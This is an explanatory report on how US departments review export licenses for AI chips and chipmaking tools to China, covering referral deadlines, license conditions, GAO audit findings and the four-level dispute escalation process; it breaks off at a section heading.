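# How US departments review export licenses for AI chips and chipmaking tools, and how they settle disagreements

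## What an export license is and who reviews it

An export license is permission from the US government to send a particular item to particular parties abroad for a stated use. A company usually needs one to sell advanced AI chips (the processors that train and run large AI models) or chipmaking tools to a customer in China. The company applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review the application before BIS acts on it. If the departments disagree, the case can go through three committees and finally to the president.

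The Commerce Department handles export licenses for chips and chipmaking tools because they are "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates dual-use trade under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department handles most weapons exports through a separate system, and the Treasury administers restrictions that follow from sanctions, according to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2020), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

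Under BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on processing applications, a license covers only the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described, and BIS can revoke it without notice. It generally lasts four years. The quantities and values in it are the exporter's good-faith estimates, and exporters leave a substantial number of licenses partly unused, according to BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024), a paper on its licensing policy toward China. The total value of approved licenses is therefore higher than the value of actual exports, usually by an unknown amount.

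### Requirement, policy and decision

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and what the recipient will do with it. BIS's Commerce Control List gives each item a classification number and a reason for control, and the exporter checks the number against the destination. An item that isn't on the list can still need a license if it is going to a military end use, or to a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. In fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), US companies exported only $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licenses, or 0.4 percent of all US exports, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

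Reviewers judge each application by a license review policy that the rules state in advance. Under a "presumption of denial," they presume they will deny the application, and the applicant has to give them a reason for an exception. Under "case-by-case review," they presume neither approval nor denial. In its license decision, BIS may approve the application (with or without conditions), deny it, or return it without action. Returning it without action means sending it back undecided, typically because information is missing or wrong.

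"Export controls are not export bans," BIS wrote in its 2024 paper. Sichuan University, for example, is on the Entity List, so exporters need a license to supply it, but applications for all items are reviewed case by case. BIS reported that the decisions included approvals of components for treating tumors and infectious diseases at the university's hospital.

The four departments jointly set the review policy for each party on the Entity List, then apply it to individual applications. A department that dislikes a result may have lost the argument over that application or an earlier argument over the policy. An administration can also let more chips into China without changing the license requirement, either by softening the review policy or by deciding cases more leniently under the existing one.

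### Why chips and chipmaking tools for China need licenses

Before October 2022, exporters already needed licenses to send China military and spacecraft items and dual-use goods on internationally agreed lists. On October 7, 2022, BIS added country-wide controls on advanced computing chips, which it linked to military AI and supercomputing, and on the equipment needed to make such chips. The rules also restricted what US persons could do to help Chinese chipmakers. BIS tightened the controls in October 2023.

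BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists a later restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip, which companies had been shipping to China without a license, and a new license requirement for tools going to Korean- and Taiwanese-owned plants in China. In May 2025, however, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a January plan to extend chip licensing to nearly the whole world.

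The newest revision took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it creates a license requirement for chips in data centers that supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever the data center is. It also adds requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered customers. In its press release, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. This is unusual because neither is among the four departments that ordinarily review license applications, so a requirement can come from agencies that don't normally decide cases under it.

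### What each department looks for

Defense, State and Energy each have authority to review any application submitted to BIS. A department can also tell BIS that it does not need to see certain types of application, and BIS then processes those without it. Part 750 lists each department's main concerns by the regulatory reason for control, but it explains little of how the departments reason about them. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the first of the three dispute committees from 2015 to June 2021, later described that reasoning and the committee's work in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (2021).

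The Defense Department, which the administration has also called the Department of War since 2025, assesses whether and how an export could strengthen the recipient country's military. Under the rules, its main concerns are national security, regional stability and encryption.

The Energy Department checks whether an export could be used in nuclear weapons work. Chip-related exports can raise this concern. In July 2025, for example, BIS announced a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design software and hardware to Chinese parties that BIS called critical to China's nuclear weapons modernization.

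The rules list more concerns for State than for any other reviewing department, including missile technology, crime control and sanctions. Kim summarized State's interest as foreign policy, meaning whether the export would help relations with the recipient country and serve US aims there.

Commerce administers the system and also has its own view of the economic consequences. It usually argues from foreign availability: if a Chinese buyer can get an equivalent product from a non-US supplier, the American company loses the sale under a denial, and the buyer can still get the product. BIS noted in 2024 that Congress has required the government to consider foreign availability since 1969. The argument also reflects a longer-run worry that lost sales weaken the US industrial base, the companies whose research the military also draws on.

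Kim maintained that Commerce's role is not to advocate for industry at the expense of security, and that it votes to deny a license whenever the harm is clear, whatever the economic cost. She was well placed to know, but she was also a former Commerce employee writing against a proposed amendment that she believed would have let any one agency dominate the process, so she had a stake in presenting Commerce as even-handed. Her account of the other departments' concerns is less contentious and fits the rules.

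Concern for the industrial base can also be a reason to deny a license. The licensing statute requires the government to assess an export's effect on the *defense* industrial base and to deny a license if the effect would be significantly negative. The applicant has to disclose, for instance, whether the export would allow significant production of defense-relevant items outside the United States. Exporting a chipmaking tool could plausibly raise both considerations, because it would bring revenue to the tool's American maker and add production capacity abroad.

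According to Kim, all four departments aim to avoid harming national security, but they disagree about what that covers. They tend to agree when an export has an obvious military or weapons use. In other cases, each department defines national security by its own mission, the facts of the case and, to an extent, the political climate. Selling an AI chip to a Chinese internet company is clearly one of these cases, because the sale is commercial, the possible military benefit is indirect, and nobody can determine from the application form how large that benefit would be.

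### The legal basis

The statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). It replaced the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had lapsed more than once, so presidents had to use emergency powers to keep the controls in force. ECRA has no expiry date.

The review procedure is older and comes from Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*, which President Bill Clinton signed on December 5, 1995, during one of those lapses. His message to Congress, printed as *Revisions to the Export Control Regulations* (1995), set out two basic principles. The government must resolve every application, or refer it to the president, within 90 days, and State, Defense, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (since absorbed into State) may review any application. The second principle let Defense review more applications than before. Under the earlier law, according to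 a March 1984 White House paper in the Reagan Library, Defense could review applications for countries to which the government controlled exports for national security purposes. The order left the final decision with the Secretary of Commerce, subject to the procedure for disputes.

ECRA gives this arrangement limited support. The U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls* provisions require the president to rely on the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, among others, and require licensing decisions to involve the "appropriate Federal agencies". For the general procedure, Congress added only a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that controls should be administered consistently with Clinton's order. Under a similar passage, Commerce should try to process applications within 30 days. Defense's right to see a given chip application and the deadline for resolving it therefore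 rest largely on an executive order, which a president can amend without a vote in Congress, and on regulations that repeat it.

### How many applications, and how many succeed

BIS processed 24,782 license applications in fiscal 2013 and 37,943 in fiscal 2023, a rise of 53 percent, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. Of the 2023 applications, BIS approved 32,365 (85 percent), returned 4,998 without action (13 percent) and denied 580 (2 percent). The average application took 38 days, including the time other departments spent on it.

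The 85 percent figure depends partly on counting the returned applications. Without them, BIS approved 98 percent of the applications it either approved or denied. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has pointed out that the choice to include or exclude returned applications changes the reported approval rates for China and the policy argument based on them.

Most of the total also has nothing to do with AI chips. About half of the 2023 applications concerned military items, spacecraft and firearms that the State Department used to control, and many of the largest buyers of such goods are US allies. China accounted for 24,048 of the 189,814 applications that BIS's licensing officers decided from fiscal 2018 to 2022, or roughly one in eight, according to Commerce's inspector general (Commerce OIG (2024)). Applications involving China are approved less often and take longer. The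 government approved about 69.9 percent of them in fiscal 2022, in an average of 77 days against about 40 for all countries, according to testimony by the head of BIS that Shepardson reported for Reuters. The figures for China also include goods other than chips.

Approval rates don't count deals for which companies never sought a license. BIS has observed that exporters mostly file applications they expect to succeed, because the review policies are public. This alone can produce a high approval rate under a strict policy.

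According to the newest annual report, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, taking 62 days on average. BIS published no overall approval rate for the year.

### What outsiders can see

Section 1761(h) of ECRA makes license applications confidential, and the departments share their deliberations only with officials who need to know them. When BIS intends to deny a license, Part 750 requires it to tell the applicant the legal basis, any changes that might lead to approval and, as far as national security and foreign policy allow, the considerations behind the decision. According to Kim, though, the applicant does not learn what each department argued or what new information a department provided.

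So anyone studying a dispute over chips has to work from partial evidence. The statute, the executive order and the regulations are public, and they specify exactly who may do what and by when, but they don't show whether officials follow them.

Auditors can test that. GAO interviewed officials in all four departments for its 2025 audit and obtained internal procedures, and the inspector general has access to Commerce's records. But their reports mostly give totals and anonymized examples, and seldom show what each department wanted in a named company's case. The reports can also contain errors. For example, a table in the GAO audit describes the 37,943 applications of 2023 as "reviewed and approved", but BIS's breakdown shows that the number includes applications that were denied or returned.

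Former officials such as Kim can explain how the committees reason, but they rely on memory and have a stake in how events are portrayed. The public usually learns what positions departments took in a pending case from reporters who cite anonymous sources. Those accounts may well be right, but readers cannot check them, and the sources have often just lost the dispute they are describing.

The last kind of source is released records. Congress can obtain licensing data and sometimes gets it published, and a 2025 law now requires yearly reports to two committees on some applications (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The figures in these records deserve more trust than the commentary around them. In 2024, BIS described its approvals for Chinese companies on the Entity List as the product of interagency review under published policies. In its fiscal 2025 report, BIS called the previous administration's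 handling of license applications "rubber-stamping".

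## Referral, recommendations and license conditions

In Part 750, BIS sets deadlines, in calendar days, for sharing an application with the departments and for their answers. These deadlines largely repeat those in Clinton's 1995 executive order, but the two texts differ in a few places, and the differences matter most when a department is late.

### From registration to referral

The review period starts when BIS registers an application by entering it into the electronic licensing system. If errors prevent registration, BIS tries to contact the applicant to correct them. If it can't reach the applicant, it returns the application unregistered with a list of the errors. BIS treats a resubmitted application as new and doesn't count the time already spent.

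BIS then has nine days to act on the application. It must check that the applicant has classified the item correctly and ask for any missing information or documents. If the sale doesn't need a license, BIS returns the application and tells the applicant why. Otherwise it either decides the case itself or refers it to all the reviewing departments at the same time, with its recommendations and analysis.

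Clinton's order lets Defense, State and Energy each review any license application they choose. BIS may grant or move to deny an application in the first nine days only if it doesn't have to refer the application. It doesn't have to refer an application to a department that has said it doesn't need to see that type, an arrangement Part 750 calls a "delegation of authority." Part 750 also says BIS will decide applications without referral "to the maximum extent possible," which suggests wider discretion than the order gives it.

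Each reviewing department therefore decides for itself which applications to leave to BIS. Energy could leave a certain type of chip application to BIS while Defense kept reviewing every one. Neither text requires anyone to publish the delegations, so an applicant can't tell from the rules which departments will review its case. BIS may also consult departments outside the usual group, such as Justice, which has an interest in encryption and in devices for secretly intercepting communications.

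### Ten days to ask, thirty days to answer

A reviewing department has ten days from receiving the referral to tell BIS what information is missing. BIS must promptly ask the applicant for it, and the days the department spends waiting don't count toward the deadlines. Several other events also pause the deadlines. Clinton's order lets the department ask again if the new information shows that it needs more, but Part 750 doesn't mention a second request.

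Within thirty days the department must recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. According to GAO, a department can in practice also recommend returning the application without action. The departments may first discuss the case in specialist groups. Part 750 lists four, all chaired by the State Department. They cover missile technology, nuclear exports, chemical and biological weapons, and remote-sensing spacecraft. None specializes in semiconductors, but the missile or nuclear group could take up a chip application if the buyer or end use raised missile or nuclear concerns.

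Suppose BIS registers an application to sell AI chips to a Chinese internet company on March 1 and takes the full nine days to refer it. The departments receive the referral on March 10 and have until March 20 to ask for missing information and until April 9 to make a recommendation. If Defense asks on March 20 which data centers will house the chips and gets the answer on April 3, Part 750 doesn't count those fourteen days, and the deadline moves to April 23. Clinton's order, however, allows thirty days from receipt of the referral "and all required information," which, read literally, gives Defense until May 3.

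BIS and the departments can take 39 days to review an application without missing a deadline, even when they ask no questions and have no disagreements. This is longer than the 30-day goal Congress set in ECRA. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014), a guide for exporters, says that a precisely written application will "not necessarily" get through in under forty days.

### Late objections and objections without reasons

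A department that objects to a license must recommend denial within the thirty days, give its reasons, and cite both a statute and a regulation. This report calls a recommendation that meets these requirements a "valid objection", though neither text uses the phrase. Part 750 still names the lapsed Export Administration Act of 1979 in this passage, but the natural statute to cite now is ECRA.

ECRA's most specific ground for denial is harm to the defense industrial base. The U.S. Code (2023) defines this as a reduction in the availability of a US-made item the government is likely to buy for national security, in US production of an item developed through government-funded research, or in the employment of people whose skills are needed for such production. A department could plausibly rely on the first if it believed sales to China were using up chips the Pentagon wanted.

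When a department recommends denial, the regulation it cites will often be the license review policy for the item. If that policy is a presumption of denial, citing it provides most of the justification. Under case-by-case review, the department presumably has to explain what is wrong with the particular buyer or use. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review with strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

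A department that recommends approval doesn't have to give reasons. The text doesn't require reasons for recommending approval with a condition either.

If a department provides no valid objection within thirty days, the rules treat it as having no objection to BIS's final decision (deemed non-objection). In the example without any questions, suppose Defense sends a full and well-argued objection on April 10, one day late. BIS may then issue the license as if Defense had no objection.

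A department that misses the deadline is treated as accepting whatever BIS decides, including a denial. BIS can still read Defense's late letter, agree with it and deny the license, because Part 750 lets it consult other departments about any application. But Defense can no longer force a dispute by itself. If State objected in time, the case still goes to the Operating Committee, where Defense has a seat. Neither text specifies whether a department that missed the deadline could then appeal the committee's decision.

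Now suppose Defense answers on March 25 but writes only that BIS should deny the license. Under the rule, this has the same effect as not answering, because the recommendation gives no reasons or legal grounds. Defense can still add them until the deadline on April 9.

An objection with little explanation is harder to classify. Defense might write that the sale would harm national security and cite ECRA and the review policy, but explain no further. That seems to satisfy the rule, which sets no standard of proof and assigns nobody to judge the quality of the reasons. BIS would have to judge them first, possibly in a case where it wanted to approve the license. GAO's 2025 audit gives no example of BIS using the rule against a late or unreasoned objection. BIS may well prefer not to, since it has to work with the same departments on later applications.

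### What the reviewers can see

GAO conducted that audit from February 2024 to June 2025 at the request of Senator Charles Schumer. Its evidence on the interagency review came from interviews, written answers and internal procedures, and the report doesn't describe sampling any license files. The findings are good evidence that certain things happened, but they don't show how often.

BIS and the reviewers work in different data systems. BIS processes applications in CUESS, its own unclassified system. Referrals pass from there into USXPORTS, a classified system run by Defense, where the reviewers enter their recommendations. BIS keeps many of its supporting documents on a classified SharePoint site, including Bona Fides Information Reports, in which BIS assesses the risk that a foreign party will misuse an item or divert it to someone else.

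Reviewers need BIS's approval to use the SharePoint site, and officials at Defense and Energy told GAO that few of their staff have that approval. Energy officials also said that BIS doesn't upload the risk reports to USXPORTS, so they don't always know when a report exists and may not look for it. That report could be the most useful document in the case when an unfamiliar Chinese company wants to buy AI chips.

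The ten-day step does little to solve this, because it requires BIS to get missing information from the applicant, but BIS already has the risk report.

Some officials told GAO that they had at times recommended denial to trigger the dispute process, because the departments share more information once a case is in dispute. BIS sends relevant material by classified email before the interagency meetings. This makes sense given the deadline, because a reviewer who still lacks a document on day thirty can approve, deny or stay silent, and only a denial reliably keeps the case open. But the same officials acknowledged that the tactic can waste staff time and lengthen processing.

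The tactic also makes dispute counts hard to interpret, because some recommendations to deny began as requests for a file. GAO doesn't say how often this happened or which departments did it. Since a denial needs legal grounds, these officials must sometimes have written objections they had not decided to press.

BIS agreed that no single system holds everything the reviewers say they need. It suggested changing CUESS so that documents would transfer into USXPORTS, and creating a classified portal that all reviewers could use. In its 2025 budget request, BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin a wider modernization. It also told GAO that Defense would be responsible for adding information-sharing functions to USXPORTS. Defense officials replied, in effect, that USXPORTS was supposed to be the official licensing database for every department and that BIS doesn't use it that way.

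GAO judged these practices against general federal standards for sharing information and cited a policy statement in ECRA that calls for "seamless access" among the departments. It did not accuse BIS of breaking Part 750, which requires a referral to include "all necessary recommendations and analysis." It is debatable whether a separately stored risk report counts as necessary analysis.

### Why conditions are the usual compromise

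A license condition is a requirement on a party named in the license. Breaking a condition violates the EAR and can lead to administrative or criminal penalties. BIS also adds "riders," which contain only explanations or reminders but still put the exporter on notice of what they cover.

Conditions can limit the quantity of an item, who may use it and what they may do with it, or require the exporter to file reports. In January 2004, GAO counted 54 standard conditions, such as a ban on military use. Officials also wrote custom conditions for individual licenses. GAO gave the example of a license for chipmaking equipment, which might specify the feature size of the circuits the buyer could make, meaning how small their components could be. Such a condition would let an American toolmaker sell a machine for making older kinds of chips while forbidding the buyer to use it for advanced ones.

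Conditions can help settle disagreements between departments because a reviewer often objects to only one part of a sale, such as a particular user or the possibility of resale. If a condition removes that part, the exporter keeps the rest of the sale and the reviewer no longer needs a denial. An Under Secretary of Commerce said in 2002 that conditions relieved concerns that might otherwise lead to denial. BIS can ask the applicant to accept a proposed condition while the case is pending, and the applicant has reason to agree because a restricted license is usually worth more to a company than none.

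The procedure also encourages officials to recommend conditions rather than denial. An official who recommends denial has to give legal grounds and, if other departments disagree, defend them before the Operating Committee. Proposing a condition that every department accepts avoids this work. If the departments disagree about the condition, that dispute also goes to the committee.

From fiscal 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for what GAO called countries of concern, and 99 percent of those licenses carried conditions. China was the largest recipient. Some conditions only required paperwork, and many restated the law, which is why BIS later cut them back. A license with conditions was therefore not necessarily a compromise. There is no equally broad count for recent chip licenses.

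BIS has also explained that reviewers add restrictive conditions to a license when the application uses phrases such as "including but not limited to", which suggest that the company hasn't settled the details of the deal.

### The seven licenses

A department that gives up its objection in return for a condition relies on BIS to put that condition in the license. Officials at Defense, State and Energy told GAO that BIS had removed their recommended conditions without consulting them. Defense identified seven licenses from which it said BIS had removed at least one condition after the Operating Committee had agreed to it. The end users were in places including China, India, Singapore and Ukraine. GAO doesn't name the companies or the items, so it's unclear whether any of the licenses covered AI chips.

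Defense officials discovered the removals by accident. While reviewing new applications, they searched older licenses for precedents and saw that the conditions were no longer there.

BIS gave GAO a different answer for each group of licenses:

| Licenses | BIS's reply |
|---|---|
| Three | It removed conditions that repeated assurances the exporter had already given. |
| Two | It removed conditions about items or end uses that the applicant hadn't requested or that didn't apply to the transaction. |
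| Two | It did ultimately impose conditions. |

BIS admitted removing conditions from five of the seven licenses and argued that the conditions had been unnecessary. Its reply on the other two seems to conflict with Defense's account. GAO doesn't say whether the conditions BIS imposed were the ones the committee had agreed on.

For the five, BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent to the reviewing departments in November 2014. In it, BIS announced a standard opening statement for every license and told reviewers they no longer needed conditions that merely repeated the EAR. BIS explained to exporters in its FAQs that a license covers only what the applicant described, so a company that never asked to sell to a military user may not do so, and a condition reading "No military end use" adds nothing. BIS dropped that condition from general use, along with "Civil end use only" and the standard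 ban on resale without permission. It could still add a condition if the applicant had left the end use vague or had asked for something the government wanted to refuse.

By that reasoning, BIS's defense is fairly strong for the two licenses with unrequested items or uses, but weaker for the three with repeated assurances. An exporter's assurance about how the buyer will use a machine may well limit the scope of the license. A promise to send BIS a report every six months is harder to read as part of the "end use," and a breach would be easier to punish if the promise were also a condition. BIS can treat a license as void if the applicant made a false statement to get it, but an applicant can make a promise sincerely and later fail to keep it.

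In 2014, Clif Burns, an export lawyer writing on Export Law Blog, doubted that the dropped conditions were all redundant. He argued that the EAR's general prohibitions didn't explicitly forbid a buyer to pass a licensed item to someone else in the same country. In his reading, the ban worked through the standard condition against resale and transfer, so dropping that condition might accidentally allow such transfers. BIS answered in its FAQs that a license doesn't authorize a transfer the applicant never requested. The limit on a license's scope now appears in Part 750 as well as on the license, which should support BIS's position.

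The memorandum's status is also in dispute. BIS told exporters in 2014 that it had made the change "in coordination with our interagency partners." But Defense officials told GAO that it wasn't clear whether the reviewing departments had ever agreed to the directives, and that the memorandum was outdated and confusing. They said the leaders of both Defense and BIS now accept that the memorandum doesn't let BIS remove a condition without consulting the department that recommended it. State and Energy officials shared the concern that BIS's guidance had led to misinterpretation.

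Removing conditions is open to a procedural objection even if every removed condition was redundant. Under Part 750, the Operating Committee chair's decision becomes final if no department appeals within five days. A department that accepted the decision because of its conditions would have no reason to appeal, and the five days would probably have passed by the time it noticed a change.

BIS told GAO that in 2023 it had agreed to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memorandum and to send such cases for interagency discussion and dispute resolution instead. GAO doubted that this would be enough. According to Defense, BIS removed the conditions in the seven cases after the dispute process had taken place. GAO gives no dates for the seven licenses, so it is unclear from these cases whether BIS has kept to the agreement.

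GAO recommended that Commerce give the reviewers access to all relevant information on each application, consult them before changing conditions they had recommended, and agree with them on written guidance. It also recommended a long-term workforce plan. Commerce agreed with all four recommendations. In December 2025, it told GAO it didn't plan to respond further, and GAO lists all four as open. GAO gives priority status only to the workforce plan, on which Commerce had no update in May 2026.

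Commerce's inspector general reviewed 76 of the 17,801 applications for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, none of the 76 approvals was contrary to the EAR. If the sample was random, that result would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 4 percent, or nearly 700 licenses. More importantly, the inspector general checked whether the approvals followed the regulations, and a license could pass that test even if a condition that Defense considered essential had been dropped.

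### After the goods have left

Once the goods are abroad, compliance with a license condition depends heavily on people outside the United States. Under Part 750, the exporter is responsible for the terms of its license, except for those directed at someone else. It must tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them and, if the license requires it, obtain a written acknowledgment. In January 2004, GAO reported that only 5 of the 25 companies it had visited had a copy of their license conditions. BIS introduced the requirement to give this notice in writing in *Revision of Licensee's Responsibility To Communicate License Conditions* (2004), which took effect that December.

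BIS can order a shipment in transit to turn back, but Part 750's section on revocation has no similar step for goods that have already arrived. If BIS later allows exports of the same item without a license, the exporter and the buyer are no longer bound by license conditions that wouldn't apply to such an export. Tight restrictions on a chip sold this year could therefore end because of a later decision about chips in general.

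BIS relies largely on end-use checks, which are visits to the foreign company, to find out whether a buyer complies with its license conditions. Monitoring this compliance is part of the checks' official purpose, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. A visit before approval is called a pre-license check, and one after delivery is called a post-shipment verification.

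BIS carries out few post-shipment verifications. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2020 to 2024, against about 9.3 million exports. Most exports don't need a license, so the share of licensed shipments that BIS checked must be higher than this comparison suggests. BIS also failed to follow through on some of the checks it had selected. Of the 642, 99 remained open in its system, including 23 that it had never conducted. BIS management learned of the problem from the auditors. In 13 other cases, staff hadn't put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the internal watch list that BIS uses to screen future exports.

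Even a completed visit may not test the license condition. In GAO's 2004 audit, 36 percent of the companies it visited or spoke with in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia said that US officials hadn't asked about compliance with license conditions or tried to verify it. Three-quarters of the officials who had carried out checks said they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics. These figures are old, and Commerce said at the time that it was improving the process. Visits are also a limited check on chipmaking tools, because an officer can count the machines on a factory floor but can't tell from that what size of circuit the plant makes with them when no officer is there.

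The Chinese government can also prevent officers from carrying out checks. A BIS official said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024) that China hadn't allowed a check in more than two years before BIS changed its policy in October 2022. But the inspector general counted 84 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2021 and 62 in fiscal 2022. Those totals include Hong Kong, which may explain the discrepancy.

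BIS keeps an Unverified List of parties whose reliability it couldn't confirm. Under the 2022 policy, it can move a company from that list to the Entity List if a check doesn't take place within 60 days. BIS completed more than 130 checks in China the following year. The threat of listing puts a company's future purchases at risk, so it is weakest against a buyer that already has all the chips or tools it wants.

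## The four levels of escalation

If the departments disagree about a license application, the case goes to the Operating Committee (OC), whose chair normally decides it alone. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), then to the Export Administration Review Board (EARB), and finally to the president. The ACEP and the EARB decide by majority vote.

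The rules are in two texts. Clinton's 1995 order specifies who sits on each committee, and the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* reprints it with its later amendments. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, the section of Part 750 that covers disputes, repeats the order's deadlines and most of its decision rules.

### The Operating Committee

A case goes to the OC automatically when the departments disagree on its outcome, so nobody has to sign an appeal at this stage. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the chair. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy each send a representative, so Commerce has a member in addition to the chair. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA's Nonproliferation Center also send nonvoting representatives. The committee may invite other agencies when a case concerns them. Kim, the former chair, says these guests have included NASA and the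 National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that they make no formal recommendation.

In most cases, the OC's chair decides without a vote after the four departments make their recommendations. Neither text bars the chair from siding with one department against the other three. The chair must also consider anything the applicant presents in person at an "open OC session." BIS's procedures don't mention applicants appearing in person at the higher levels.

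In practice, according to Kim, the chair is a civil servant whose job is to be neutral and independent despite working for Commerce. Clinton's order leaves the choice of chair to the Secretary and doesn't require a civil servant.

The chair must inform the departments of the decision within 14 days after the deadline for their recommendations. BIS's web page *Operating Committee (OC)* describes the chair as doing so "on average within 14 days." If that is accurate, some decisions take longer than the rule allows.

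### The Advisory Committee on Export Policy

A department has five calendar days after receiving the chair's decision to appeal it to the ACEP. The appeal must be in writing and cite both a statute and a regulation. It must come from a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee or someone properly acting in such a post. If no department appeals in time, the chair's decision is final.

The civil servant who argued the case at the OC therefore can't appeal it alone. Within the five days, he or she has to persuade a senior political appointee that the license is worth a dispute with another department.

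The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration chairs the ACEP, and State, Defense and Energy send officials of the same rank. A deputy assistant secretary may attend and vote in an assistant secretary's place. The Joint Chiefs and the CIA again take part without voting. Each department has one vote, according to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012), and the majority decides. The chair must inform the departments of the result within 11 days of receiving the appeal.

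Kim, who was also the ACEP's executive secretary, wrote that it focuses on cases where the regulations and policy are unclear, or where reasonable people at the OC could disagree. The ACEP also gives the OC guidance for similar applications, so an appeal over one chipmaking tool could affect many later sales of the same kind.

### The Export Administration Review Board and the president

A department that loses the vote at the ACEP has another five days to appeal to the EARB. This time the head of the department has to write to the Secretary of Commerce, who chairs the board, and again cite a statute and a regulation. The Secretary can also call a meeting on the case within those five days without waiting for an appeal.

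The board's voting members are the secretaries of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. They can't name alternates, but a deputy or acting head may take a secretary's place. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the Director of Central Intelligence are nonvoting members. The board decides by majority, and the Secretary of Commerce must report the result within 11 days of receiving the appeal.

The Secretary of Homeland Security may have a fifth seat on the board, with a vote in some cases. A 1977 executive order, which President George W. Bush amended in 2003, makes the Secretary a member for issues within the department's authority. The National Research Council also treated Homeland Security as part of the board's review, but Clinton's order doesn't list the post.

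Clinton's order provides a second way to reach the board, which BIS's procedures leave out. The Secretary of Commerce must refer a license case to the board if any board member, or the head of another department with an interest in the matter, asks. The order sets no deadline for the request and doesn't require the department to have lost at the ACEP first. But in these cases the board only makes a recommendation to the Secretary, whereas its vote on an appeal is binding unless a department takes the case to the president.

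The EARB rarely meets on license cases. In 2012 the National Research Council reported that the board had not met in more than twenty years. If so, it had not met under the procedure Clinton introduced in 1995. In October 2021, Kim also described escalation to the board as rare, nine months after the departments' senior officials held a series of meetings on Huawei licenses.

A department that dissents from the board's decision has five days to appeal to the president, again by a letter from its head. Neither text requires this letter to cite legal grounds. The president has no deadline for deciding and no stated standard to apply.

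### How the deadlines add up to 90 days

The deadlines for the steps use up all 90 days that the government has to resolve an application or refer it to the president. The last column gives the dates for an application that BIS registers on March 1.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS refers the application | 9 | 9 | March 10 |
| Departments make recommendations | 30 | 39 | April 9 |
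| OC chair decides | 14 | 53 | April 23 |
| A department appeals to the ACEP | 5 | 58 | April 28 |
| ACEP decides | 11 | 69 | May 9 |
| A department appeals to the EARB | 5 | 74 | May 14 |
| EARB decides | 11 | 85 | May 25 |
| A department appeals to the president | 5 | 90 | May 30 |

Some cases will take longer than 90 days without breaking the rules, because pauses don't count toward the limit. The limit also only requires the government to refer the case to the president by day 90, so the president can then take months to decide.

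A committee that decides late faces no stated penalty, whereas a department that misses its thirty-day deadline at the earlier stage loses its right to object.

In its fiscal 2025 report, BIS said its 62-day average was well below the 90-day "statutory benchmark," although that limit comes from the executive order. The comparison favors BIS because the 90 days allow time for a case to go through every level of escalation, and the departments agree on the great majority of applications.

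### A hypothetical two-against-two split

Suppose an American company applies to sell etching machines to a Chinese company that makes older kinds of chips. The license review policy is case-by-case, and BIS registers the application on March 1. Commerce recommends approval because the buyer could otherwise get similar machines from Japan, but with a condition that limits the machines to making older chips. State agrees. Defense recommends denial because it thinks the buyer could adapt the machines to make chips for the Chinese military. Energy also recommends denial, because one of the buyer's customers does nuclear weapons work. Both departments submit their objections before April 9, with reasons and legal citations.

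The even split has no special effect at the OC because the chair doesn't decide by counting votes. On April 23, after considering the arguments, the chair approves the license with the condition. Defense appeals on April 28 in a letter from a Senate-confirmed official. The ACEP votes on May 9, and the departments again split two to two.

The ACEP now has no majority for either result. According to Kim, the OC chair's decision stands when the ACEP ties. BIS would therefore issue the license.

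If the chair had instead denied the license on April 23, State could have appealed, and the same tied vote would have left the denial in place. The side that lost at the OC needs three of the four votes at the ACEP to overturn the chair's decision, so the chair's view decides the case when the departments are evenly divided and nobody changes position.

Neither Clinton's order nor BIS's procedures include this rule for ties, so a department could contest the practice on that ground. Kim is still a good source for it because she helped run the ACEP for six years. The rule may be missing because the original order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so a full committee couldn't tie. State absorbed that agency in 1999, which left four votes.

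It is also unclear whether Defense could appeal after a tie. Clinton's order lets a department appeal if it dissents from the ACEP's "majority vote decision," but a tied committee hasn't made one. Defense could argue that a tie has the same effect as a decision against it, or the Secretary of Defense could ask for a referral to the EARB by the second route. The board would then only advise the Secretary of Commerce, whose department supported the sale. If the board also split two to two, neither text provides a way to break the tie.

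### Why a civil servant decides first

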